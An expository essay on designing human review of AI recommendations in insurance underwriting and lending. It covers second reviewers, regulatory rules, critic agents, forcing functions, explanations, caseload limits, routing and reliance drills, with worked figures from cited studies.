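Nearly all of these legal duties belong to companies. Under the GDPR, the organisation in charge of the data must protect the applicant's rights. Under the AI Act, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the bank or insurer must assign people to do so. EIOPA's opinion and the NAIC bulletin concern insurers, and the American credit rules concern lenders. An underwriter helps her employer meet these duties, but an applicant who wants to enforce them would normally go to the company or its regulator.

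The underwriter's own duties come mainly from her job and from fraud law. She has to stay within her authority, follow the guidelines, make honest use of the time she has, and give her real reasons when someone asks. She must not falsify an input or certify a review she didn't do. These duties apply whether or not she predicts fires or defaults better than the AI system.

The company has to make the premises of the argument true by giving underwriters the evidence behind a recommendation, enough time to read it, and protection if they disagree. A contract clause making an underwriter accept full responsibility for every file doesn't meet that obligation, because it gives her no more time or information.

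Suppose the three underwriters write to their manager that they can properly check 1,260 of the 3,000 files each month and ask what he wants them to do with the rest. If he tells them to sign everything, they should refuse to certify reviews they haven't done. If he replaces the certificate with a plain record that nobody reviewed those files, they can at least sign honestly, and the manager is now the one who decided to accept 1,740 recommendations without review.

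## Separation of duties and the second reviewer

Separation of duties means dividing a process so that no one person or system can both propose and complete a consequential decision. For example, an AI system may be able to recommend a policy but not bind it. A company can also divide the human part of the work, because a manager who sets the caseload, approves exceptions and reports on how well the review works can hide a bad decision in any of these duties.

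Suppose two underwriters must both approve the policy on the shop. Under two-person approval, which banks often call the four-eyes principle, one careless or dishonest underwriter cannot bind the insurer alone. It helps less if both report to the branch manager who is short of his target. In the earlier model, an underwriter who expects blame for mistaken overrides objects only if she puts the chance that the recommendation is wrong above 40%, so if both underwriters put it at 30%, both will sign.

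Independent reporting lines address this. If one of the two reviewers reports to a head of risk whose pay doesn't depend on premium, nobody blames her for caution. Her threshold may then be closer to 10%, in which case she refuses the application.

Staff rotation brings in the other person later. A different underwriter handles the shop's renewal and has no earlier decision to defend.

Later, someone outside the branch audits a sample of signed files. If auditors pick 5% of 1,000 files at random, and the underwriters missed 20 errors, the sample will contain about one of them. Audits therefore correct few errors, but they are good at exposing habits. If an underwriter signed 100 of the 1,000 files unread, there is a 99% chance that the auditors will pick at least one of those.

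### Which roles to keep apart

AI-assisted underwriting involves at least six roles that can conflict.

| Role | Who shouldn't also hold it | What could otherwise happen |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the model's thresholds | Anyone with a sales target | A sales director lowers the confidence needed for automatic approval from 0.80 to 0.60, and doubtful files stop reaching an underwriter |
| Entering data | Anyone paid for closing the case | A loan officer changes the customer's debts until the score passes |
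| Recommending | Whoever makes the final decision | A misread document leads straight to a binding policy |
| Deciding | Anyone who earns commission on the case | An underwriter approves a bad risk for the money |
| Approving exceptions | The underwriter who wants the exception | An underwriter waives the wiring rule for a favoured broker |
| Checking quality | Anyone whose decisions are under review | A manager has only his branch's best files audited |

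Thresholds need particular care because one change can affect thousands of files without leaving a trace in any of them. Data entry is easy to overlook, but loan officers at the bank Berg and colleagues studied used it to get around the software's rejections.

A small insurer that can't spare six people can still let one person hold different roles on different files, so that an underwriter audits only policies she didn't sign.

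### How much a second reviewer can catch

Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of the AI's wrong recommendations. If their misses are independent, 16% of the wrong recommendations (40% × 40%) will get past both reviewers.

In practice, reviewers tend to miss some of the same errors. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. To derive the formula, score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. Each reviewer's score then has an average of m and a variance of m(1 − m), so the covariance between the two scores is r × m(1 − m). The chance that both miss is the product of the averages plus the covariance:

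both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m).

| Correlation | Both miss | Missed out of 50 errors | Extra errors the second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 14 | 6 |
| 1 (the second reviewer copies the first) | 40% | 20 | 0 |

Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 70%. Each reviewer misses 40% overall. If they work separately, 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones get past both of them, or 25% of all errors. The correlation between their misses is about 0.38.

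The correlation can also be negative. If one reviewer knows wiring and the other knows business accounts, each may catch what the other misses, so together they could miss less than 16%.

The formula leaves out false overrides, which add up when either reviewer can change a recommendation. In the earlier example with 1,000 files, a single reviewer missed 20 errors and overrode 19 correct recommendations. Two independent reviewers would miss 8 errors but override about 38 correct recommendations, so total errors would rise from 39 to about 46.

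With the earlier loan figures, that can still save a lender money, since preventing 12 more defaults saves $1,080,000 and refusing about 19 more good loans costs roughly $190,000. The lender could keep more of those good loans by sending applications on which the reviewers disagree to a third person instead of refusing those applications.

### Two people watching one system

Experiments suggest that two people who share a task often do no better than one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), using simulated flights and the same kind of faulty aid as in Skitka's earlier experiment. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in crews of two.

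On average, participants overlooked 1.85 of the six events the aid missed (omission errors) and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions (commission errors). A second crew member made no significant difference to either number. Teaching people about these errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

However, each crew was more like two underwriters who discuss a file and give one answer than two who decide independently. Both members were responsible for watching the instruments, but only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve.

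In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), the psychologist Dietlind Cymek tested whether people put in less effort when they share a task. Participants cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who had a partner and expected to be judged only on the team's performance made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the two partners' combined results were no better than those of one person working alone.

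A similar drop in underwriting would reduce each reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 45%. Two independent reviewers would then miss about 30% of errors (0.55²), which is still better than the 40% missed by one reviewer at the original rate. But if the two reviewers' misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would miss about 43%, which is worse than that one reviewer.

Cymek also found that when participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pair did better than a single person. An insurer could get closer to these conditions by recording each reviewer's findings separately and telling each how many errors they missed.

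Hospitals have similar trouble with double checks of medication. Human Reliability, a consultancy, cites a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues that found insufficient evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors than single checks. The consultancy distinguishes independent checks from primed ones, in which the second checker already knows what the first found and may look only for confirmation. If a file already contains an AI recommendation and a colleague's approval, both prime the underwriter who reviews it next.

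### Germany's two votes

BaFin's *MaRisk* (2026), the German financial regulator's minimum requirements for risk management, is meant to make the second opinion on a loan independent of the first. The front office initiates loans, and the back office gives a separate opinion on them. The two must have separate lines of management up to and including the management board.

A loan that carries significant risk normally needs approving votes from both the front office and the back office. If they disagree, the bank must refuse the loan or send the decision to a higher level. If a committee decides, the bank must set voting rules that prevent the other members from outvoting the back office.

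BaFin requires the back office to do at least a plausibility check of whether the front office's vote is well supported and whether the size and form of the loan are justifiable. The back office doesn't have to repeat the front office's work. The person who casts the second vote must have access to all the important loan documents, but might not read them. If an AI summary overstates a company's income, the front office's argument may be plausible and still wrong. The second vote therefore seems better suited to catching bad judgment than errors of fact.

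Many loans need only one vote because they are classed as low-risk. Each bank decides which loans qualify, and BaFin expects standardised retail lending to be among them, which could well include the couple's mortgage. Very small banks may do without the two votes if the management board itself processes and decides on the riskier loans. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, the April 2026 draft of the rules defined "very small" as having up to €1 billion in assets and excluded the significant banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly.

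BaFin's rules also require a bank to describe any use of automated models when it sets out who may decide what, and to specify the products, customer segments and limits for which it allows automated decisions. Responsibility for the quality of the lending process must lie outside the front office. Letting a front-office sales director lower the model's threshold alone would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

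### A second reviewer with different incentives

*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) provides good evidence for a second vote of this kind. Berg examined 75,000 mortgage applications at a major European bank that required approval from risk management when an application's data made it look riskier than a certain threshold. The bank changed that threshold during the study. Applications just above and just below the threshold are very similar except for the extra approval, so comparing them shows what the approval contributes. Berg found that involving risk management reduced default rates by more than 50%.

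According to an earlier draft (Berg, 2014), most banks deliberately create opposing incentives by making loan officers responsible for volume and risk managers for risk. In his slides on the study, Berg compares risk managers to the devil's advocate in the Catholic Church, who argued against making someone a saint. The devil's advocate knew no more than anyone else and candidates rarely failed, but Berg writes that the advocate's presence was enough to enforce appropriate behaviour.

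A loan officer who expects a sceptical colleague to read his applications may never submit the weak ones, so a bank shouldn't judge a second reviewer by how many loans she refuses. But a lower default rate doesn't prove that having a second reviewer is profitable, because the bank may also have lost borrowers who would have repaid.

The first reviewer can also adapt in less helpful ways. A loan officer who expects a risk manager to always lower ratings could raise them beforehand. Brown, Schaller and colleagues conclude that their findings on small business lending point to the limits of the four-eyes principle.

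### What rotation brings to light

Someone who has recommended a loan may not want to report that it is going badly. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied this problem at a large multinational bank in Argentina. Each business borrower had one loan officer, who recommended how much to lend and rated the borrower's risk every month on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. The bank recommended that no officer keep a borrower for more than three years.

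Near the end of the second year, when a change of officer was unlikely, the ratings did little to predict default. Borrowers rated 2 were no more likely to default than borrowers rated 1, after the researchers accounted for other banks' ratings of the same companies. By the end of the third year, when a change was close, borrowers rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

The officers' ratings improved even for borrowers they ended up keeping, so the prospect of a successor seems to have been enough to cause the improvement. A computer also rated the same borrowers from their financial statements and repayment history. Its ratings showed no such pattern, so it is unlikely that the borrowers had changed.

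The officers had a career reason to report bad news themselves before they left. Those who downgraded a borrower in the third year later managed 15% fewer companies, but the damage to an officer's career was two to four times larger if a successor exposed the bad news. These figures come from a 2008 draft, but the version that Hertzberg and colleagues published in 2010 also reports that officers became more accurate when they expected rotation.

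Renewals create a similar problem in insurance. An underwriter who approved the shop last year has a reason to accept a recommendation that nothing has changed, because finding the fuse box now would expose her mistake. A colleague who takes over the renewal would get credit for finding it.

Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, found that rotation can also hurt performance. If an officer's knowledge is soft information that nobody can verify, the bank can't tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a bad loan, so officers put in less effort. Rotation therefore suits a shop with inspection reports on file better than a borrower whom the bank knows mainly through conversations.

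### What Freddie Mac requires for AI

American companies that sell mortgages to Freddie Mac or service them now have to separate duties for AI specifically. Freddie Mac's *Guide Bulletin 2025-17* (2025) announced the rules on AI and machine learning, effective March 3, 2026, in Sections 1302.2 and 1302.8 of its guide. The bulletin calls the rules a "governance framework" and doesn't itself mention separation of duties.

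The law firm Cooley writes in *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers* that Freddie Mac requires "segregation of duties with documented accountability structures and lines of communication", along with regular internal and external audits and monitoring for bias and declining performance. The trade publication HousingWire reports that companies must also document escalation paths, and that the rules cover AI tools from vendors.

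As Cooley describes it, this requirement is much less specific than BaFin's two votes. It seems to concern who is accountable for an AI system, and a lender could probably comply without having a second person approve any loan. Freddie Mac also lists Section 1302.8 under cyber risk when it sets out what its reviews of these companies cover, next to the sections on information security and disaster recovery. Complying with the section may therefore not give a lender an independent check on its underwriters' decisions.

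### Whether a second AI counts

If a second underwriter is too expensive, an insurer might use a second AI agent instead. In Roy and Singh's system, one agent drafts a recommendation and a critic agent reviews it. The critic is instructed to act as a sceptical internal reviewer, check every stated fact against the submission, look for breaches of the guidelines and test the decision against at least one hypothetical scenario. The first agent then revises its draft once before the underwriter sees it.

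In one case, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar with cocktails. The first agent recommended cover at standard restaurant rates. The critic pointed out the contradiction, and the revised recommendation made cover conditional on clarifying it.

Over 500 test cases, the critic raised the share of correct recommendations from 92% to 96%, cutting errors from about 40 to about 20. Accuracy rose most in complex cases, from 85% to 93%, compared with 98% to 99% in simple ones. In a separate test of 30 files with deliberate contradictions, the system detected 13 without the critic and 27 with it.

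The critic caught 87% of real issues, and about one in eight of its flags was a false alarm. It added five minutes of processing per case and raised the cost of running the models from $0.29 to $0.55. Few human checks could find as many errors for an extra $0.26.

But both agents ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they weren't independent and may well have shared some blind spots. In one case, neither agent fully recognised that a daycare centre on the premises triggered a special underwriting rule. Roy and Singh suggest that a critic trained on past underwriting reviews might do better. Even if the critic ran on a different model, it would read the same documents, so a good forgery could mislead both agents.

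The study also can't show whether the system outperforms ordinary underwriters. It treated the experts' decisions as the right answers, so the human baseline was 100% correct by definition. For complex cases, though, the paper gives a human benchmark of 98%, which seems inconsistent with that definition. Roy and Singh used curated test cases and say their results should count as an upper bound until someone tests the system in real work.

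The study also did not measure how many of the remaining 20 errors the underwriters caught. Roy and Singh say that reviewers easily spotted the few remaining breaches of the guidelines, but they give no catch rate for wrong decisions. They list the override rate among their measures but do not report it. Underwriters spent only 5 to 10 minutes on each case after the AI had finished, and Roy and Singh acknowledge that underwriters may over-rely on its recommendations.

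A critic could make this worse if the underwriter assumes it has already found the errors. In a 2023 study by Cymek and colleagues, people looked for defects on circuit boards. Gizmodo reports that they found fewer if they believed a competent robot had already checked the board. Talking Logistics' *“Social Loafing” in Human-Robot Teams* (2023) gives the averages as 3.3 of five defects with the robot and 4.2 without it.

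The next table applies the earlier rates and an assumed false override rate of 2% to Roy and Singh's 500 cases. It shows what happens if the critic makes the underwriter less careful.

| | Errors reaching the underwriter | Catch rate | Errors left | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 40 | 60% | 16 | about 9 | about 25 |
| Critic, same care | 20 | 60% | 8 | about 10 | about 18 |
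| Critic, less care | 20 | 45% | 11 | about 10 | about 21 |

The critic is worth having even if the underwriter becomes less careful, because the total is still lower than without it. But in the last row the underwriter no longer improves the result, since accepting every recommendation would leave 20 errors. The catch rate could also fall because the errors that get past the critic are harder to find, even if the underwriter makes the same effort.

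A second AI can therefore do part of a second reviewer's work, but it doesn't by itself separate any duties. Whoever controls the first agent will often control the critic too, and a sales director who could rewrite both sets of instructions could quickly make the critic more lenient. An insurer could reduce this risk by giving the risk department control of the critic and recording every run. Even then, nobody can hold the critic accountable for a decision. BaFin's rules describe the second vote as the work of an employee outside the front office, so a German bank would have trouble counting a critic agent's review as that vote.

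### The costs of a second reviewer

With a fixed number of staff, a second review of every file can lead to fewer corrections. The three underwriters from earlier have 25,200 minutes a month, enough to check 1,000 files once at 20 minutes each and catch 30 of the 50 errors. If every file needs two checks, they can finish only 630 files, which contain 31 or 32 errors. Two independent reviewers would catch about 26 of these, and two reviewers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 would catch about 23. The other 370 files would have to wait or go through unchecked.

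The insurer could hire more people instead. A second check of 1,000 files takes about 333 hours and catches 12 more errors if the reviewers are independent, or 6 if the correlation is 0.5. At $60 an hour, catching each extra error costs about $1,700 in the first case and $3,300 in the second. That is cheap if the error would lead to a $90,000 default, but hard to justify on a small policy where the likely loss is a few hundred dollars. BaFin's exemption for low-risk loans makes sense for the same reason.

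The effect of delay is harder to measure. If files wait two days for a second signature, some good applicants will go to a faster competitor. The company will probably record these cases as withdrawn applications, although they affect the business in the same way as wrong refusals.

The second signature can also dilute responsibility. If the shop burns down, the underwriter can say she relied on the reviewer to catch any mistake, and the reviewer can say he only checked whether her reasoning was plausible. A company can prevent some of this by having each person sign for specific checks, such as "I compared the wiring date with the inspection report".

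If the underwriter checks only the wiring and the reviewer checks only the price, each fact gets a single check. An underwriter who misses 40% of wiring errors will let those errors through, however many other people sign the file without checking the wiring. The company has to choose which facts are important enough for both people to check, and have each check them without seeing the other's answers.

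## Designing the review and limiting the caseload

An underwriter can write down her own decision before she sees the AI system's recommendation, much as two human reviewers can answer separately. If she has already written that she would decline the application because of the fuse box, and the system then recommends binding the policy, she at least knows that she disagrees with it. It is less certain that this improves her final decision.

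### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether 150 people from Spain judged cases differently before and after seeing an AI's assessment. Each participant read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

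The people who had judged first then saw the assessment and could keep or change their answer. Only 43% were right after this, compared with 34% in the other group, and the difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, 31% of those who judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 30% of the others. So people lost most of the benefit of judging first once they saw the wrong advice.

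Only 25 of the 150 people in the first experiment accepted the wrong assessment outright. There were three possible ratings, so the figures imply that another 67 chose "medium", even though the witnesses all pointed one way. An underwriter might compromise similarly by binding the shop at a higher premium when her own answer was to decline it. An insurer could prevent this by sending the file to a second reviewer whenever her first answer differs from the recommendation. Agudo and colleagues likewise suggest that an outside auditor or a committee should make the final decision in such disagreements.

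If an underwriter records her answer before she sees the AI's recommendation, reviewers can also tell when the recommendation changes her mind. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if her first answer already matches the recommendation, nobody can tell whether she relied on it.

The main drawback is that the AI system saves the underwriter no time if she has to work through the whole file unaided. A faster version shows her the extracted facts with their sources and hides the recommendation until she has entered a decision. Committing to an answer first could also make under-reliance on the AI worse. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 decisions in which 27 people initially disagreed with an AI, and found that the more confident they were, the less likely they were to switch. Keeping their own answer is only useful if their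 confidence is justified, and the loan specialists who thought they had more insight than the AI were mistaken.

### Forcing people to think

Designers can also make the underwriter wait or act before seeing the recommendation, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions on people choosing which ingredient to replace to reduce a meal's carbohydrates. To see the AI's suggestion, some had to click, some had to make their own choice first, and some had to wait 30 seconds. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

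| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right despite wrong advice, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI, and overall accuracy barely changed. These averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. This estimate is rough and the drop may be chance, but a real drop of that size would matter a great deal in underwriting. If an AI system were wrong on 50 of 1,000 files, the same changes in accuracy would lead underwriters to correct about 10 more of its errors but make about 48 more errors on the files it got right.

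Later research gives this worry some support. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) sums up the evidence as showing that forcing functions reduce over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance. In other words, people become more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

More specific prompts may work better. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study on predicting diabetes in which guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. So instead of making the underwriter wait, the software could ask her on which page the inspector confirms the new wiring. A general warning seems much weaker. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells. On patterns where the AI gave wrong advice, participants who got a warning about errors were wrong 32% of the time in the first phase, compared with 35% for those who got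 no warning and 4% for those who worked without the AI.

Underwriters may dislike the designs that help them most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective forcing functions frustrating or cumbersome. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A satisfaction survey is therefore a bad way to choose between designs.

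### Why explanations can fail to reveal errors

An explanation helps an underwriter detect errors only if it looks different when the recommendation is wrong. Let e be the AI system's error rate, and suppose it gives a convincing reason for a share r of its right recommendations and a share w of its wrong ones. Then

chance of error after a convincing reason = e × w / [e × w + (1 − e) × r].

Suppose the system is wrong on 5% of files and can argue convincingly for 95% of its recommendations, at the same rate for right and wrong ones. After an underwriter reads a convincing argument, the chance that the recommendation is wrong is still 5%. She has learned nothing about whether it is right, but she may feel more certain and agree more often.

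This fits the results of a 2022 lending pilot with 121 lay people, reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues found that showing people the predicted profit or loss on a loan made them follow the AI more often, especially when it was wrong. When the AI wrongly predicts a default, it also predicts a loss, which makes refusing the loan look prudent.

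Language models have made explanations more fluent but have not solved this problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted incomes or school results with help from GPT-4o. The written explanations, which ranged from neutral to extremely persuasive, made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often. None meaningfully changed accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone.

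Arguments on both sides may be more useful. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people science problems too hard for them to solve, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The paper's accuracy figures imply the following acceptance rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
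|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether the answer is right or wrong, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The first conclusion seems too strong, since the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only 5. With 25 people in each group, the advantage of the two-sided version could also be partly luck. Still, it would cost an insurer little to ask its AI system for the best case against each recommendation and test whether its underwriters catch more errors.

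### Showing the passage in the file

Unlike a fluent argument, a quotation from the file can help the underwriter judge whether the AI system is right. Suppose the system can find a sentence in the inspection report confirming new wiring in 95% of the files where the wiring is new, but in only 10% of those where it wrongly identifies the wiring as new. By the same formula, its 5% chance of error falls to about 0.6% when it produces the sentence and rises to nearly 50% when it can't. A missing quotation is therefore a very good reason to investigate.

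The best recent test of this approach comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). Sixty-six law students checked whether debt collectors had met seven legal requirements for winning a case that the debtor hadn't answered. The files averaged about 55 pages. For half of the students, an AI system recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the relevant passages.

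The system extracted quotations before it wrote its recommendation. Ordinary software then searched the original file for each quotation and discarded any it couldn't find, which prevented invented quotations from reaching the reader. The student could click through to the highlighted page.

Students with the system were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 26% less time on each requirement. They caught most of its mistakes, but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. The gains were largest when students had to search many pages for a fact. For example, errors about the balance of the debt fell by 62%. The improvement could have been due to chance on tasks that took more reasoning, such as tracing who had owned the debt.

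But no group saw the recommendations without the quotations, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the quotations. Other evidence is mixed. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which sources helped people reject wrong answers from language models. However, in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which studied decisions about tutoring, written reasons increased over-reliance and highlighting passages in the text made no notable difference.

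Quotations also do little to reveal omissions. If the AI system overlooks the driving record of the courier firm's main driver, it won't quote that record. The insurer can partly fix this by listing the facts that every recommendation must cite, such as the driving record, and requiring the recommendation to show a blank where the system found nothing. A forged invoice remains a problem because the system can quote it accurately.

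All this suggests that an underwriter needs more than a single score if she can check the facts behind it, which the loan specialists could not do.

### Limiting the number of files

These designs only help underwriters who have time to use them. An insurer can set a case limit by timing careful people as they do the full check, then dividing the available hours by the time per file. At 20 minutes a file, an underwriter with 140 hours a month has a limit of 420 files.

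Worledge and colleagues estimate that attorneys at the court in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each debt case. Research assistants who followed detailed guidelines needed 14 minutes, so the attorneys spend less than a third of the time that a thorough check seems to take.

It is better to set the limit in minutes than in files. Otherwise a manager can stay within a 420-file limit even as the easy files move to automatic processing and the remaining ones take 40 minutes each.

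A monthly limit doesn't protect underwriters in a busy week, so they also need the right to stop the queue. In the busy week from the earlier example, the team would stop after 315 files and leave 85 waiting. If 200 new files arrive the following week, the team has 285 to review and clears the backlog. Stopping the queue delays some decisions by a few days and might lose the insurer some customers.

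Stopping the queue can't fix a permanent overload. If 3,000 files arrive each month, the backlog grows by 1,740 a month until the insurer hires people, accepts fewer applications or lets some through without review. An underwriter may also hesitate to stop the queue if doing so would make the branch miss its target. It is safer for the software to stop issuing new recommendations automatically when the waiting files would take more than, say, two days to check.

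### Sending the riskiest files to a person

If the team can check only 1,260 of the 3,000 files, the choice of files matters a great deal. Suppose, as before, that 150 recommendations are wrong, and that underwriters catch 60% of the wrong recommendations they review but wrongly change 2% of the right ones they review. A routing model picks the files for review.

| Share of wrong recommendations in the checked files | Caught | Missed | Errors added | Total |
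|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (good routing) | 72 | 78 | about 23 | about 101 |
| 42% (random choice) | about 38 | about 112 | about 24 | about 136 |
| 20% (bad routing) | 18 | 132 | about 25 | about 157 |

Good routing leaves 35 fewer errors than choosing files at random and needs no extra staff, but bad routing leaves more than the 150 errors expected without review. If h is the share of all wrong recommendations that are in the checked files, the total number of errors is about 175 − 93h. Review therefore reduces errors only if routing sends underwriters at least 27% of the wrong recommendations, and routing beats random choice only if it sends them more than 42%.

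Routing often relies on the AI system's own confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions where it had low confidence, which gives some reason to think this can work. But people also had trouble with those 76. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 points on questions the AI had got right, but by only 5 points, possibly by chance, on those it had got wrong. If the files that reach underwriters are also the hardest, the catch rate will be below 60%. At 45%, good routing would leave about 119 errors instead of 101.

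Sending low-confidence cases to human review doesn't catch errors that the system makes with high confidence. Strict rules catch only some of these errors, because a rule can fail when the system misreads a field. In the prototype by Singh and Bhowmick, the rule on drivers' violations uses the number that a language model took from the application, not the separate lookup of the driving record. Most of the prototype's wrong decisions were on questions of judgment, which no strict rule covers.

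The insurer needs to check a random sample of the files that the routing model rates as safe, because otherwise it will never learn which errors the model misses. Suppose the team spends 100 of its 1,260 checks on such a sample. It would find about one wrong recommendation in the sample each month if routing is good, and about four if routing is bad. One month isn't enough to tell good routing from bad, but after six months the totals would be about 8 and 24. When routing is good, the insurer catches roughly four or five fewer errors a month by checking the sample, since those 100 checks would have found more errors in the risky files.

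### Testing the human check

An insurer can measure the catch rate by planting files with known errors. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly altering an AI system's advice to see whether its users notice, much as companies send employees fake scam emails. The paper reports no trial of this method.

The investigator first chooses an error that a competent person would notice without the AI system. The error should also resemble the system's real ones, because underwriters who spot a misplaced decimal point in a premium may still miss a driving record buried in free text. Next, the investigator makes sure that the drill can't cause harm. In insurance, the software must block a planted policy from binding. Afterwards, someone tells the underwriter what happened.

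Suppose the insurer plants 50 wrong recommendations among the files that the three underwriters check. At 20 minutes each, checking them takes about 17 hours, or 4% of the team's month. If the underwriters catch 30, the insurer can be fairly confident that the true catch rate is between 46% and 74%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a working review from one that catches 20%, but about 17 planted files per person are too few to rank the underwriters.

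Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can make staff anxious or teach them to reject good advice, so an insurer should also measure false overrides. With good routing, the team makes about 95 overrides a month. An experienced underwriter could re-examine those files without knowing the original decisions and find that about 23 of the overrides were mistakes.

The planted errors also make errors more common, which may make people more alert than usual. Fifty extra errors hardly matter if the AI system already makes 150, but if it makes ten, the test could overstate the normal catch rate. (If alertness really does rise, the insurer might decide to keep planting files for that reason alone.)

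Time per file is useful mainly for catching reviews that were too short. An underwriter who spends ten seconds on a 55-page file hasn't read it, but one who keeps it open for 20 minutes may be reading carefully or talking on the phone. Managers should be careful about making time a target, because underwriters can easily leave files open.

Accepting and overriding should take about the same effort. According to Agudo and colleagues, the official's role in many public-sector systems is to confirm or modify the AI's assessment. With RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons use to estimate the risk of reoffending, an official who changes the estimate needs a second person to validate the change. This may prevent careless overrides, but it makes disagreeing with the tool more work than agreeing with it.

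An insurer could require underwriters to write one sentence whether they accept or override the AI's recommendation, naming the fact that decided the case and the page it is on. In the earlier model of commercial pressure, removing the extra burden of an override lowers the underwriter's threshold for overriding from 40% to 33%. If each sentence takes a minute, writing one for each of 1,260 files takes 21 hours a month, enough time for 63 checks.

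Defaults matter for the same reason. In the debt experiment, if a student hadn't answered a requirement within ten minutes, the website recorded it as satisfied. An insurer that treated unfinished reviews as acceptances would approve cases whenever its underwriters ran out of time to review them.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

A low override rate shows that the final decisions are about as accurate as the AI system's recommendations. It doesn't show that the system is good or that the underwriters agree with it after careful thought, though a manager may read it that way. If underwriters override 1% of yes-or-no recommendations, their accuracy can differ from the system's by at most one percentage point. That override rate is good if the system is right on 99.5% of files and bad if it is right on 80%.

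Acceptance rates become more useful when the insurer knows how accurate the recommendations are, for example from careful rechecks of random files. Then

catch rate ≤ override rate / AI error rate.

If the system is wrong on 5% of files and underwriters override 1%, they catch at most 20% of the errors. Comparing the two rates can reveal a bad review in this way, but an override rate close to the error rate doesn't prove that the review is good. The earlier reviewer's 49 overrides nearly matched the system's 50 errors, yet 19 of those overrides were mistakes.

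A reviewer who approves every case may have found no problems or may not have read the files, so agreement alone is weak evidence of careful review. Worledge and colleagues studied an example that involved no AI system. They took a random sample of 92 debt cases in which the collector had requested judgment, and found that the Los Angeles court had granted all 92, although six had defects that should have prevented this.

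Agudo and colleagues report that Catalan officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, even though only 18% of the inmates it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. The other 82% of those ratings were not necessarily wrong, since an 18% risk could still be well above average. But the two figures together give reason to doubt that the officials agree because they have checked the ratings.

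### Routine files without a reviewer

If people add so little to the review of easy files, an insurer might reasonably stop asking them to review those files. In the example, with good routing, the 1,740 unchecked files contain only 30 wrong recommendations. Reviewers hired to check them all would catch 18 of these errors but add about 34 new ones, leaving 16 more errors than before. The checks would take 580 hours a month and cost $34,800 at $60 an hour.

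The best reply is that some errors cost more than others. If the 30 wrong recommendations would approve loans that default at a cost of $90,000 each, catching 18 of them saves $1.62 million. The 34 good loans that underwriters refuse cost the lender about $340,000. So the lender should pay for the checks, but an insurer of small policies should not, because a mistake there costs a few hundred dollars either way. Whether a case counts as routine should therefore depend on the size of the possible loss as well as the chance of an error.

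Refusals need more caution than approvals because wrong refusals rarely come to light and European law restricts automating refusals in lending. A company could let the AI system approve small, simple applications without human review and send every proposed refusal to a person.

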